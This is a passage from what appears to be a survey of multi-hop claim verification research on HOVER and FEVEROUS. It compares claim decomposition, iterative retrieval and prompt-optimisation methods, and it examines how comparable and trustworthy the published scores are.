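1. **Retrieve.** A model called LUKE picks out up to three names in the claim, here *East/West* and Anatoly Ravikovich. BM25 searches for each name separately.
2. **Refine.** A large language model reads the results with the whole claim in view, discards what is irrelevant and rewrites the rest as one short paragraph. This is a necessary step, because a word-matching search for "East/West" also returns articles on districts of Leeds and Vancouver.
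3. **Calibrate.** The model gives a verdict, its reasoning and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is below 0.90 on HOVER or 0.85 on FEVEROUS-S, the model re-examines the reasoning and may change the verdict.

The first verdict on the *East/West* claim was "refutes" with a confidence of 0.7, on the grounds that the evidence about Menshikov was insufficient. The second look changed the verdict to "supports", which was correct.

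The method mostly moves the intermediate reasoning into the writing of the short paragraph, where the model still has to work out that the unnamed actor is Menshikov. It can do this only if the search has found his name and films, but the method searches only for names in the claim. For the Cameron claim, it would look up Cameron and *Interstellar* but not Nolan.

Sun and colleagues removed each step in turn. The scores are macro-F1 in the open-book setting, with DeepSeek-Coder as the backbone model.

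| Version | 2-hop | 3-hop | 4-hop | FEVEROUS-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.33 | 63.98 | 60.95 | 72.55 |
| One search with the whole claim | 69.15 | 63.37 | 60.34 | 63.46 |
| Without refinement | 66.15 | 60.29 | 57.50 | 70.41 |
| Without the second look | 65.19 | 61.69 | 60.53 | 69.57 |

Searching by name makes a large difference on FEVEROUS-S but almost none on HOVER. Refinement adds about three points at every number of hops. However, none of the versions adds splitting to the method, so the table shows that the three steps are useful but doesn't show that leaving claims whole is better.

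The case for checking whole claims looks even weaker with another backbone model, Qwen3-32B. The full method beat BiDeV, which splits claims, by 0.5 to 3.9 points. Without its second look at doubtful verdicts, it trailed BiDeV by 1.4 to 2.1 points on 2-hop claims, 3-hop claims and FEVEROUS-S, and was level on 4-hop claims. Its lead therefore seems to come from the second look, which a system that splits claims could also use. *ReflectFact* already reviews its steps in a similar way.

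On 2-hop claims, FOLK and ProgramFC scored higher than Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate in the main comparison. Sun and colleagues suggest that short claims are easier to split correctly. Pan and colleagues' audit supports this, since faulty programs caused far fewer of ProgramFC's failures on 2-hop claims than on 4-hop claims.

### Learning how finely to split

Other researchers still split claims but try to find the right size for the parts. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) measure size as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts, so a part with one fact has size 0 and a part with four has size 2. They found that different verifiers are most confident at different sizes. Llama 3 8B, when given retrieved passages, was most confident on single facts, while a smaller T5 model trained for the task was most confident on parts with four.

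The DyDecomp system therefore learns when to stop splitting a claim. A small network takes the current parts as input and determines whether a larger model should divide one of them in two. The network's reward is the change in the verifier's confidence, measured as the gap between the probabilities of "true" and "false". This reward requires no correct labels for the parts, but it also increases when the verifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

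Verdicts seem to have improved in some of the tests. On two-fact and four-fact claims from the search engine Perplexity, accuracy rose by an average of 0.12 over four fixed splitting prompts. On comparable claims from ChatGPT, confidence rose but accuracy mostly fell. On four-fact ChatGPT claims, DyDecomp with retrieved passages was right 65% of the time, compared with 81% to 89% for the fixed prompts.

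The tendency to reject claims may explain both results. Half of the fixed-prompt scores on the four-fact ChatGPT claims are exactly 83.5%, the score a system would get by rejecting every claim if 83.5% of them were false. The corresponding figure for the Perplexity claims is 39.2%. A method that rejects less often would then score higher on the Perplexity claims and lower on the ChatGPT claims, even if it were no better at telling true claims from false ones.

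*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that splits the claims. The model first finds the part of the sentence that can be checked against evidence, rewrites it to make sense on its own, notes relations such as cause or negation, and then writes the sub-claims. Several of Hu and colleagues' error types correspond to a failure in one of these steps.

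An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learned to imitate splits from the 405-billion-parameter version. It then trained with GRPO, the method used for *Veri-R1*, on a reward with three equal parts: correct format, a quality checklist that another model applies to each sub-claim, and the verifier's accuracy. The last of these is

r = 1 − (p̄ − ℓ)²

where p̄ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the verifier gives the sub-claims, and ℓ is 1 if the original sentence is supported and 0 if it isn't. A good split of a true sentence is therefore one whose parts the verifier approves with confidence.

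Averaged over six tests on text from chatbots, these splits led to a macro-F1 of 71.75:

| Splitting method | Average number of parts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 22.9 | 65.51 |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.3 | 69.76 |
| New prompt, Llama 8B untrained | 7.8 | 69.17 |
| New prompt, Llama 405B untrained | 8.7 | 71.07 |
| New prompt, Llama 8B trained | 8.1 | 71.75 |
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 65.91 |

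Splitting too little or too much gave poor results. On the long BingChat answers, DyDecomp hardly split at all and caught only 8% of the unsupported ones, while FActScore produced many parts that were often redundant.

One version of the model was trained without the checklist or the imitation stage and rewarded only for format and the verifier's accuracy. It learned to split less, going from 2.0 parts per sentence to 1.5. With fewer parts, macro-F1 rose from 67.5 to 72.7 on Perplexity sentences, which resembled the training data, but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 on FELM.

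Magomere and colleagues compare ways of splitting a claim but include no unsplit baseline, so their results show which way works better but not whether splitting improves the verdict. They also acknowledge that they did not test on multi-hop benchmarks.

### Extracting one fact at a time

*Fact in Fragments* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the links between the parts. Its system, AFEV, extracts a fact, checks it and uses the result to decide what to extract next. The paper's example is a claim that a Catalan football club trains at the Ciutat Esportiva Joan Gamper and that an ambassador of the club starred in *Kickboxer: Retaliation* and won the Ballon d'Or.

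The first fact is that a Catalan club trains at this ground. GPT-3.5 labels it as supported and names the club as FC Barcelona in its explanation. That name can then replace "that football club" in the second fact, which becomes that an ambassador of FC Barcelona starred in the film.

AFEV has two other safeguards against lost context. It includes the original claim in the model's input for each fact check, and it bases the final verdict on the facts, their labels and the written explanations together. One mistaken check therefore doesn't automatically lead it to reject the claim.

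On HOVER, AFEV had a macro-F1 of 78.76, compared with 76.89 for CURE, the best of the trained models in the same table. This lead is small and may not come from splitting the claim, because AFEV also trains a model to rank the evidence and picks a solved example for each fact, and either of these could explain the difference.

### Splitting only what a direct check rejects

*GraphCheck* comes closest to a direct test of claim splitting on HOVER. GPT-4o turns the claim into a graph of simple relations, with placeholders for people and things the claim doesn't name. For example, in a claim about a musician in Tall Birds who plays percussion for a band formed in Issaquah, Washington, the musician (Davey Brozowski) and the band (Modest Mouse) each get a placeholder. FLAN-T5 fills in the placeholders and then checks every relation.

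The order matters because "Issaquah, Washington" is a better search term than "Tall Birds", which could refer to animals. GraphCheck tries up to five orders and accepts the claim if all the relations pass in any one of them. This partly offsets the bias towards rejecting claims. If each order accepted a true four-part claim 66% of the time and a claim with one false part 7% of the time, two independent attempts would raise those rates to 88% and 14%.

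A second version, DP-GraphCheck, first has FLAN-T5 check the whole claim and sends only rejected claims to the graph. The same paper reports reruns of ProgramFC and FOLK in which GPT-4o split the claims and FLAN-T5 checked the parts. The figures are macro-F1 scores. In the first three columns, the system received the gold documents along with other search results.

| Method | 2-hop, gold included | 3-hop, gold included | 4-hop, gold included | 2-hop, search only | 3-hop, search only | 4-hop, search only |
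|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 77.59 | 66.82 | 63.22 | 73.24 | 61.29 | 59.74 |
| ProgramFC, one program | 71.52 | 64.74 | 63.99 | 70.04 | 61.33 | 59.00 |
| FOLK | 69.96 | 66.23 | 65.65 | 65.13 | 59.63 | 56.10 |
| GraphCheck | 78.53 | 68.91 | 66.58 | 73.44 | 63.46 | 55.84 |
| DP-GraphCheck | 75.30 | 67.23 | 64.46 | 73.73 | 64.96 | 63.13 |

When the evidence is available, splitting a claim looks better relative to judging it whole as the number of hops rises. ProgramFC loses six points on 2-hop claims but gains nearly one on 4-hop claims, and FOLK loses almost eight on 2-hop claims but gains more than two on 4-hop claims. GraphCheck gains at every depth, with its largest gain, 3.4 points, on 4-hop claims. Because three different ways of splitting show the same trend, these results are the best evidence that splitting helps with long chains.

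The advantage disappears on 4-hop claims when the system has to find the evidence. GraphCheck scores almost four points lower than the whole-claim prompt, probably because a single missing document is enough to make one relation fail. DP-GraphCheck recovers the loss by letting the direct check accept claims first.

That first check passes every claim it rejects to the graph, whether or not the claim needs splitting. It rejected 2,015 of the 4,000 development claims. The graph then changed 327 of those verdicts to "supported", about 222 of them correctly, for a net gain of roughly 117 claims, or three percentage points. The graph never rechecked about 700 claims that the direct check had wrongly accepted. With the gold documents included, these missed errors outweighed the gain, and DP-GraphCheck scored below GraphCheck.

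On EX-FEVER, the other set of multi-hop claims in the paper, splitting every claim lowered the scores when the system had the gold documents. On 3-hop claims, judging the claim whole scored 84.84 and GraphCheck scored 81.01. With search results only, splitting helped some methods. On 2-hop claims, ProgramFC scored 72.37 and DP-GraphCheck 74.35, compared with 70.65 for judging the claim whole. Claims in EX-FEVER stay close to the wording of their sources, so a model with the right documents can match them without working out who an indirect description refers to. HOVER's writers, by contrast, replaced names with descriptions. The benefit of splitting may therefore depend on how a claim is written as well as on how many documents it needs.

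### A test that would settle the question

The difference in the GraphCheck comparison could have several explanations. GPT-4o wrote the graphs for the split versions, while FLAN-T5 judged the whole claims without GPT-4o's help. The split versions also made many more model calls and, in the search-only runs, used more documents. The verifier is weak by present standards, which favors splitting, according to Hu and colleagues.

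A better test would use one strong model to both split and judge the claims. It would supply a fixed set of passages for each claim and give the version that judges whole claims the same computing budget as the version that splits them, for example by voting over several answers. It would report results separately for two, three and four hops and for each label, since an average can hide a system that rejects too many claims. HOVER's 1,039 4-hop claims are enough to detect a difference of about three points, assuming that on a fifth of them exactly one version is right.

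The test should also separate claims whose parts a checker can look up in any order from claims where each answer leads to the next question. HOVER has both kinds at the same number of hops, as the versions of the Patrick Carpentier claim show. Splitting should help mainly with the second kind if it works by resolving descriptions, but with both if it works by making each judgement simpler.

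## Is finding the evidence harder than judging it?

Multi-hop claims are hard to find evidence for as well as hard to judge. The article that settles such a claim may share no words with it, so a system may first have to find a name in another article and then search for that name. Missing evidence hurt the first systems on HOVER and FEVEROUS far more than poor judgement did. Models from 2023 also misjudged many 4-hop claims even when they had all the evidence. Stronger models have since eliminated much of this error, but having to search for the evidence still hurts performance almost as much as before.

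### Why a single search fails

In *Baleen*, Khattab, Potts and Zaharia (2021) trace a HOVER claim about a baseball game at which Red Flaherty was an umpire. According to the claim, the most valuable player (MVP) in that game won election to the Baseball Hall of Fame. Flaherty's article lists four World Series he umpired, in 1955, 1958, 1965 and 1970. The article on the 1965 series names Sandy Koufax as MVP, and Koufax's own article confirms his election.

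The claim mentions neither Koufax nor 1965. A search on its words may find Flaherty, but may also return the article on the Hall of Fame or one on Robert Flaherty. Koufax's article mentions the Hall of Fame, but so do the articles on hundreds of other players. Even after finding Flaherty, a system has four World Series to choose from. The gold evidence covers only the 1965 Series, although the MVP of 1970, Brooks Robinson, is in the Hall of Fame too. A system that found Robinson would have valid support for the claim and still fail HOVER's joint score.

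Jiang and colleagues measured the percentage of supported claims in the development set for which one TF-IDF search finds every article the claim needs.

| Articles returned | 2-hop | 3-hop | 4-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 53.4 | 15.9 | 2.9 |
| 25 | 66.2 | 24.9 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 39.2 | 15.6 |

Their system passed only the top 20 articles to a BERT model for re-ranking, so it could have complete evidence for at most about one in 15 of the supported 4-hop claims, however well the later steps worked. The best version had a joint score of 14.9% on the development set and 15.3% on the test set, compared with 81% for people on a sample of 100 claims.

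The first FEVEROUS system had a joint score of 18% on the test set. It looked for pages whose titles matched names in the claim and used TF-IDF to fill any remaining places. According to Aly and colleagues, evidence went missing at every step:

- The top five pages included 69% of the pages needed.
- The top five sentences included 53% of the sentences needed, and the top three tables 56% of the tables.
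- The model that picked out table cells found 69% of the right ones even when it had the right table.

Together, these steps found complete evidence for 29% of claims. The joint score on the development set was 19%, and perfect verdicts would have raised it to 29% at most. Perfect retrieval would have raised it to roughly 85%, judging by the existing verifier's performance with gold evidence. Finding the evidence was clearly the harder part for this system.

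### How 73.7% accuracy goes with a joint score of 14.5%

One version of the 2020 HOVER system gave the right verdict on 73.7% of the development claims, or about 2,950. Only 580 of those verdicts came with a sentence from every supporting article, for a joint score of 14.5%. The system reached the other four-fifths of its correct verdicts from incomplete evidence. People did this far less often, with an accuracy of 88% and a joint score of 81%.

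Guessing and clues in the claims' wording explain most of this, since a model that saw no evidence was right 63.7% of the time. A model can also reach the right verdict from evidence against one part of a claim, but that evidence isn't enough for the joint score.

By a rough estimate, the search contributed little. If the system judged claims with complete evidence about as accurately as BERT judged claims with gold evidence (81%), then it had complete evidence for about 18% of claims and was right on about 72% of the rest, only eight points better than the model that read no evidence.

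### From gold evidence to open search

The 2023 comparison by Pan and colleagues allows a more direct measurement because it tested the same methods with gold evidence and with ten paragraphs retrieved by BM25. Point drops are hard to compare between rows, since a score that starts near 50 has little room to fall. The last column therefore gives the share of its lead over guessing that each method lost when it had to search for evidence. ProgramFC used five programs per claim.

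| Method | Claims | Gold evidence | Open-book | Lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramFC | 2-hop | 75.65 | 70.30 | 21% |
| ProgramFC | 3-hop | 68.48 | 63.43 | 27% |
| ProgramFC | 4-hop | 66.75 | 57.74 | 54% |
| ProgramFC | FEVEROUS-S | 92.69 | 68.06 | 58% |
| DeBERTaV3-NLI | 2-hop | 77.22 | 68.72 | 31% |
| DeBERTaV3-NLI | 3-hop | 65.98 | 60.76 | 33% |
| DeBERTaV3-NLI | 4-hop | 60.49 | 56.00 | 43% |
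| DeBERTaV3-NLI | FEVEROUS-S | 91.98 | 58.81 | 79% |

On HOVER, the loss grows with the number of hops, as the TF-IDF figures would suggest. The loss is even larger on FEVEROUS-S. Its claims are the easiest to judge, and few have multi-hop reasoning as their main difficulty, but evidence for them is among the hardest to find. One likely reason is that the search has to cover full articles, whereas on HOVER it covers only their introductions.

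### Using each answer in the next search

In iterative retrieval, a system searches several times and uses the results of one search to write the next query. ProgramFC does this in the open-book setting, running a separate search for each question or check in its program. Once it has identified Christopher Nolan as the director of *Interstellar*, for example, it includes his name in the next query.

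Pan and colleagues compared ProgramFC's searches with a single BM25 search by counting how many of the gold paragraphs were in each method's top ten. They pooled the results of all ProgramFC's searches and kept only ten paragraphs, so both methods returned the same number. ProgramFC had higher recall on every dataset. The largest gain was 37.1%, on 4-hop claims, which is probably a relative increase, like other percentages in the paper.

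Better recall did not always lead to better verdicts. The figures below are the macro-F1 points that a single program added to FLAN-T5's score.

| Evidence | 2-hop | 3-hop | 4-hop | FEVEROUS-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.4 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| Open-book | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

On FEVEROUS-S, most of the benefit appears only when the system has to search for evidence. The example programs for that dataset contain no questions, so the gain probably comes from searching for each part of a long sentence separately, not from passing names between steps. Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate, which searches for each name in a claim, had a similar pattern, with a large gain on FEVEROUS-S and almost none on HOVER.

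On 4-hop claims, the program helped only half as much in the open-book setting, even though recall improved most on these claims. One likely reason is that an early wrong answer misdirects later searches. Voting over five programs didn't solve this problem. It scored 57.74 on 4-hop claims, compared with 59.16 for a single program.

### Baleen, a retriever trained for several hops

BM25 and TF-IDF can match only words that are already in the query. Baleen uses a retriever trained on HOVER's own claims and repeats this cycle four times:

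1. The retriever takes the claim, plus any facts found so far, and returns 25 passages that it has not returned before.
2. A second model, the condenser, scores every sentence in those passages.
3. The condenser compares the best sentences with one another and keeps those that seem relevant.
4. The system adds these sentences to the claim, which becomes the next query.

After the first cycle, the query about Red Flaherty includes the sentence listing his four World Series, and after the second it includes Koufax's name. A verifier then gives a verdict on the claim based on all the collected sentences.

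A long query creates a new difficulty, because each article should match only part of it. The article on the 1965 World Series has to match "MVP" and "1965", while "Hall of Fame" and "1970" are distractions. The retriever turns every token of the query and of the passage into a vector. For each query token i, it finds the closest token in the passage:

Mᵢ = maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Here qᵢ and dⱼ are the vectors of a query token and a passage token. ColBERT, an earlier retriever, sums all the Mᵢ. Baleen sums only the largest ones, separately for the claim and for the collected facts.

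Suppose a query has four tokens. One article matches two of them closely (0.9 each) and the other two hardly at all (0.1 each), while another matches all four moderately (0.55 each). The second article scores higher if all four matches are summed (2.2 to 2.0), but the first scores higher if only the two best matches are counted (1.8 to 1.1).

Training such a retriever requires knowing which article it should find first, but HOVER's annotation doesn't include an order. Khattab and colleagues infer the order from the retriever's rankings. They count the gold articles that it ranks highly from the claim alone as the first hop. They then add the relevant facts from these articles to the query, train a new retriever to find the remaining ones, and repeat. Finally, they train a single retriever on all the hops together.

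The table gives the percentage of supported claims for which each system's 100 results included all the needed articles. ColBERT-Hop is a trained multi-hop system that the researchers built for comparison.

| System | 2-hop | 3-hop | 4-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, one search | 80.0 | 39.2 | 15.6 |
| ColBERT-Hop | 95.8 | 77.9 | 47.6 |
| Baleen, order set by a rule about titles | 97.1 | 88.3 | 65.6 |
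| Baleen, all token matches added up | 97.3 | 89.5 | 73.4 |
| Baleen | 97.7 | 93.1 | 85.1 |

The learned order and the selective matching both matter most for 4-hop claims, and the learned order matters more. The later searches contributed little on these claims. The sentences Baleen selected exactly matched the gold evidence for 4.3% of them after one search, 28.4% after two, 33.2% after three and 33.3% after four. Many 4-hop claims evidently don't require four searches in sequence, because they name several starting points that one search can find together.

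Baleen raised the joint score on HOVER's test set from 15.3% to 57.5%. Its verdicts were right on 84.5% of the development claims, compared with 81.2% for BERT with gold evidence. The comparison slightly overstates the quality of Baleen's search, since its verifier is a larger and newer model, but it still shows that a system that had to find its own evidence could compete with one that was given the gold evidence.

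On the test set, verdict accuracy was 84.9%, so about a third of the correct verdicts still lacked the evidence that the joint score requires. Retrieval was no longer the main cause, because choosing a few sentences from a hundred passages had become harder than finding the passages. Baleen's 100 results included all the needed articles for 92% of supported claims, but it narrowed the results to exactly the right set for only 64% of all claims, compared with 77% for people.

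### MRR-FV and the drifting query

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *MRR-FV* that a query drifts away from the claim as a system adds evidence to it. When they added evidence without shortening it, the similarity between query and claim fell from 0.85 at the first hop to 0.71 at the third. Their system therefore uses a small model to compress the claim and the evidence into a short new query. They trained it to imitate a large language model's compressions, then trained it further by comparing good and bad ones. With this model, similarity at the third hop was 0.79.

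However, similarity to the claim is a questionable target, because a query has to differ from the claim to find Koufax, whose name is not in it. The effect on verdicts was also small. Removing the compressor lowered test accuracy from 80.8% to 80.1% on FEVER, where most claims need only one article.

Unusually, the retriever generates the evidence sentence word by word, choosing only words that lead to a real sentence in the collection. It trains together with the verifier, so wrong verdicts also affect how it searches.

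On HOVER, MRR-FV selected slightly better evidence than Baleen but gave worse verdicts. Its evidence F1, which compares the selected sentences with the gold ones, was 82.4, 83.6 and 81.2 for two, three and four hops, while Baleen's was 81.2, 82.5 and 80.0. MRR-FV's verdicts had a macro-F1 of 71.7, 65.1 and 62.7, an average of about 66 when weighted by the number of claims. Baleen's accuracy of 84.5% implies a macro-F1 of at least 84.

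Two systems with nearly equal evidence are 18 points apart. That gap must come largely from the verifiers, so good evidence does not guarantee good verdicts. Zheng and colleagues don't make this comparison. Their table of verdicts contains only systems with lower scores, mostly those that Pan and colleagues had limited to 20 examples.

### HOVER as a test of search queries

Since 2025, researchers have also used HOVER to test methods that improve prompts automatically. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a system that searches up to three times. One prompt has a model summarize what a search found, and another has it write the next query. After each attempt, the method lists which gold articles the system found and which it missed. A language model reads this feedback and rewrites one of the prompts, and the method keeps the new prompt if the system does better with it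 on a few claims.

An example from HotpotQA, the question set from which HOVER was built, shows what such a method can learn. The starting prompt contained only an instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary. The improved prompt contains instructions to look for connected people or subjects that the summary mentions but the first search did not cover, and not to paraphrase the question. These instructions are, in effect, a description of the principle of iterative retrieval.

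The HOVER score in this work is the percentage of claims for which the searches found all the gold articles. *C-EVOLVE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same score for a method that develops three sets of prompts and combines their results. Both papers tested on 300 claims.

| Model | Study | Original prompts | Improved prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | GEPA | 35.3 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | C-Evolve | 37.7 | 50.3 |
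| GPT-4.1 mini | GEPA | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | C-Evolve | 42.0 | 51.7 |

A variant of GEPA that merges successful prompts reached 56.7 with GPT-4.1 mini. For Qwen3 8B, rewriting the prompts worked much better than adjusting the model's weights with GRPO, which reached 38.7 after more than three times as many attempts.

These figures measure retrieval, but they are easy to mistake for verdict scores, especially because Agrawal and colleagues introduce the task as verification. A score of 52.3 on HOVER means that the system found every article for 157 of 300 claims, regardless of how the model would have labelled them. A verdict score of 52 would be close to guessing, but no system could find three or four particular Wikipedia articles by chance. The score is also not comparable with Baleen's retrieval results, which count up to 100 passages and only supported claims.

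The scores are also unstable. When Li and colleagues reran GEPA's published prompts, they measured 43.3 for Qwen3 8B and 39.0 for GPT-4.1 mini, about 9 and 13 points below the original results. They describe their own method inconsistently, stating both that the system keeps only results on which most of the prompt sets agree and that it keeps all results. Keeping all results would raise the score simply by returning more articles. They also mistakenly cite a study of a controller for humanoid robots as the source for HOVER. The HOVER dataset remains in use in this field, and *AdaGEPA* (2026) also cites it.

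### Judging when the evidence is complete

The strongest evidence that judging is harder comes from ProgramFC's 2023 results on HOVER's 4-hop claims. Given gold evidence, as if its search had been perfect, ProgramFC scored 66.8. This was 9 points higher than with its own search, but still about 20 points below people, who judged 87.2% of these claims correctly. On FEVEROUS-S, by contrast, perfect search would have added 25 points, leaving at most 7 to gain from better judgement.

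The difficulty with 4-hop claims depended a lot on which models were tested. BERT, trained on all of HOVER, had already done much better in 2020, and OpenAI's o1 later came close to human accuracy on a mixed sample of HOVER claims with gold evidence. Smaller models remain further behind.

Open-book scores have risen too, but the gap between them and gold-evidence scores has changed little. Between ProgramFC in 2023 and the multi-agent system CARP in 2026, it narrowed from 9.0 to 7.9 points on 4-hop claims and from 24.6 to 21.4 on FEVEROUS-S. Most of CARP's remaining errors on FEVEROUS-S must therefore come from failing to find the evidence or to pick it out among irrelevant paragraphs. On 4-hop claims, CARP still makes more errors in judging evidence than in finding it, since it scored only 73.3 with gold evidence. A model as strong as o1 would probably make more errors in finding evidence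 than in judging it, because it makes few errors with gold evidence that people would not also make.

Joint scores for newer models also suggest that evidence is the main problem. In the Veri-R1 tests on FEVEROUS, GPT-4o's joint accuracy was less than half its label accuracy. But Pavlíček and colleagues found that small models can fail even when they are given all the evidence.

Verdict scores may even understate the search problem. A recent model that never retrieves Koufax's article may still judge the claim correctly because it learned in training that he is in the Hall of Fame. Only a measure that includes the evidence would reveal the failed search. Few later papers report HOVER's joint score, so Baleen's 57.5% from 2021 is still the main figure to compare with the 81% that people reached.

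## Can the published scores be compared and trusted?

Most papers since Baleen report only verdict scores, so readers compare methods through tables of macro-F1. Sun and colleagues published a typical table for the open-book setting in January 2026. These are its main rows, with the origin of each:

| Group | Method | 2-hop | 3-hop | 4-hop | FEVEROUS-S | Origin of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
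| Pretrained | BERT-FC | 50.68 | 49.86 | 48.57 | 51.67 | Copied from 2023 |
| Fine-tuned | DeBERTaV3-NLI | 68.72 | 60.76 | 56.00 | 58.81 | Copied from 2023 |
| In-context | FLAN-T5 | 69.02 | 60.23 | 55.42 | 63.73 | Copied from 2023 |
| Reasoning | ProgramFC | 69.78 | 60.27 | 56.41 | 65.59 | Rerun on DeepSeek-Coder |
| Reasoning | FOLK | 71.82 | 61.30 | 54.89 | 64.07 | Rerun on DeepSeek-Coder |
| Reasoning | Bootstrapping | 68.45 | 61.29 | 59.23 | 66.12 | Rerun on DeepSeek-Coder |
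| Reasoning | BiDeV | 67.85 | 62.03 | 58.87 | 68.61 | Rerun on DeepSeek-Coder |
| New method | Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate | 69.33 | 63.98 | 60.95 | 72.55 | New, on DeepSeek-Coder |

The groups in the table differ in their models, training data and the evidence they received, as well as in method. Scores seem to rise from top to bottom, as methods move from training to prompting to explicit reasoning, but the table does not isolate the effect of the method.

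### Two sets of measurements in one table

Sun and colleagues copied the first three groups of scores from Pan and colleagues, who in 2023 gave every model only 20 examples from the benchmark. The comparison omits fully trained systems, including Baleen, which judged 84.5% of HOVER's development claims correctly.

Rerunning the reasoning methods on one model, DeepSeek-Coder, makes them easier to compare with one another. But the table has no row for DeepSeek-Coder with a plain prompt and the same evidence, so some or all of Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate's 5.5-point lead over FLAN-T5 on 4-hop claims may come from the newer model. On 2-hop claims, the lead is only 0.3 points.

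The amount of evidence given to the models also differs. Pan and colleagues gave their models ten paragraphs on both benchmarks. Sun and colleagues retrieved ten documents for HOVER and five for FEVEROUS-S, the number at which Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate did best. BiDeV might have scored higher with more, because Liu and colleagues found that its scores kept rising up to ten paragraphs. Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate also runs a separate search for each of up to three names, so it may have started from more documents than a method that searches once.

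Liu and colleagues (2025) also copied the scores for all seven of Pan and colleagues' baselines. *Navigating the Noisy Crowd* (Gong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) copied the scores for the five trained baselines in the gold-evidence setting. The weak BERT-FC result that appears in several tables therefore comes from a single measurement.

### What a reported gain is a percentage of

Pan and colleagues report that ProgramFC outperforms the baselines by 14.77% on 4-hop claims with gold evidence. ProgramFC scores 66.75 and the seven baselines average 56.89. The difference of 9.86 points is 14.77% of ProgramFC's score. But the best baseline, Codex, scored 63.49, only 3.3 points below ProgramFC.

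The baseline average is low partly because BERT-FC and LisT5 scored close to chance. Adding another weak baseline would have increased the reported gain without any change to ProgramFC. The trend still appears when ProgramFC is compared with the best baseline at each depth. It is 1.6 points behind on 2-hop claims, 2.0 ahead on 3-hop claims and 3.3 ahead on 4-hop claims.

Other papers calculate their percentages differently. The calculations in the third column reproduce the published figures exactly, except for BiDeV's, which they match approximately.

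| Work | Reported gain on 4-hop claims | Calculation | Lead over the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, gold evidence | 14.77% | Lead over the average baseline, divided by the method's own score | 3.3 points |
| Wang and Shu, web search | 7.94% | Lead over the best baseline, divided by that baseline's score | 4.4 points |
| Liu and colleagues, gold evidence | 17.72% | Lead over the average baseline, divided by that average | 4.0 points |
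| Sun and colleagues, open-book | 1.72% | Lead over the best baseline, in points | 1.7 points |

The largest percentage is ten times the smallest, while the largest lead in points is less than three times the smallest. Even the leads in points depend on which baselines a team included. For example, *ReflectFact* includes a baseline called ScandiNLI and describes it as a fine-tuned version of nb-bert-large, a Norwegian language model, although HOVER's claims are in English.

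### Rankings that change with the backbone

Four teams have compared FOLK with ProgramFC on HOVER without gold evidence. Each figure is FOLK's macro-F1 score minus ProgramFC's, in points.

| Comparison | Models | 2-hop | 3-hop | 4-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Shu, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | −4.7 | +3.8 | +7.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-3.5, a later version | −2.6 | −2.6 | +0.6 |
| *GraphCheck*, 2025 | GPT-4o and FLAN-T5 | −4.9 | −1.7 | −2.9 |
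| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | DeepSeek-Coder | +2.0 | +1.0 | −1.5 |

The two comparisons rank the methods in opposite order at every depth. Wang and Shu concluded that predicates work better than programs as claims become more complex, but in the 2026 rerun FOLK, the predicate method, was ahead on shorter claims and behind on the longest. The first comparison used Google and samples of 100 claims, so differences in search and chance may explain part of the disagreement. Either way, the scores do not establish which method is better.

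Gong and colleagues tested whether ProgramFC works with weaker open models. Using gold evidence, they reran ProgramFC with Vicuna-13B and Mixtral-8x7B and also asked both models directly for a verdict.

| Models and method | 2-hop | 3-hop | 4-hop | FEVEROUS-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex and FLAN-T5, ProgramFC (2023) | 75.65 | 68.48 | 66.75 | 92.69 |
| GPT-3.5, ProgramFC (rerun by Liu and colleagues) | 74.59 | 66.75 | 65.00 | 91.23 |
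| Vicuna, plain prompt | 64.08 | 64.63 | 59.59 | 81.69 |
| Vicuna, ProgramFC | 66.07 | 60.35 | 56.74 | 87.51 |
| Mixtral, plain prompt | 67.86 | 64.03 | 62.09 | 85.06 |
| Mixtral, ProgramFC | 59.97 | 61.75 | 59.82 | 81.76 |

In Pan and colleagues' tests, ProgramFC's programs helped most on 4-hop claims. With Vicuna, they helped on 2-hop claims and FEVEROUS-S but lowered scores on longer claims, and with Mixtral they lowered every score. Gong and colleagues attribute these results to ProgramFC needing a model that can write and run programs well. This fits Pan and colleagues' audit, in which they traced most failures on 4-hop claims to faulty programs. Programs may therefore help on long claims only when a strong model writes them.

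Whether solved examples help also depends on the model. Adding them to the plain prompt lowered Vicuna's score by one to three points on all four sets and had mixed effects on Mixtral. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested newer models with different examples and found that adding examples nearly always helped.

A newer backbone does not guarantee a higher score either. Sun and colleagues ran BiDeV and Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate on Qwen3-32B, and both scored lower on all four sets than on DeepSeek-Coder. Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate stayed ahead, but its lead over BiDeV shrank from 2.0 to 0.5 points on 3-hop claims and grew from 2.1 to 3.9 on 4-hop claims. The scores may be lower because a method's prompts and settings fit the model its designers used to develop it.

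The same problem affects any rerun of a competitor's method. BiDeV's scores in the 2026 table are 5.6 points lower on 2-hop claims than those Liu and colleagues published, and 0.4 to 1.6 points lower elsewhere. Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate would trail BiDeV's published scores by 4.1 points on 2-hop claims and beat them by only about half a point on 3-hop and 4-hop claims. This comparison uses results from different models, so it is not fairer than the rerun, but it shows how much of the lead depends on the rerun.

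### Different searches and different versions of Wikipedia

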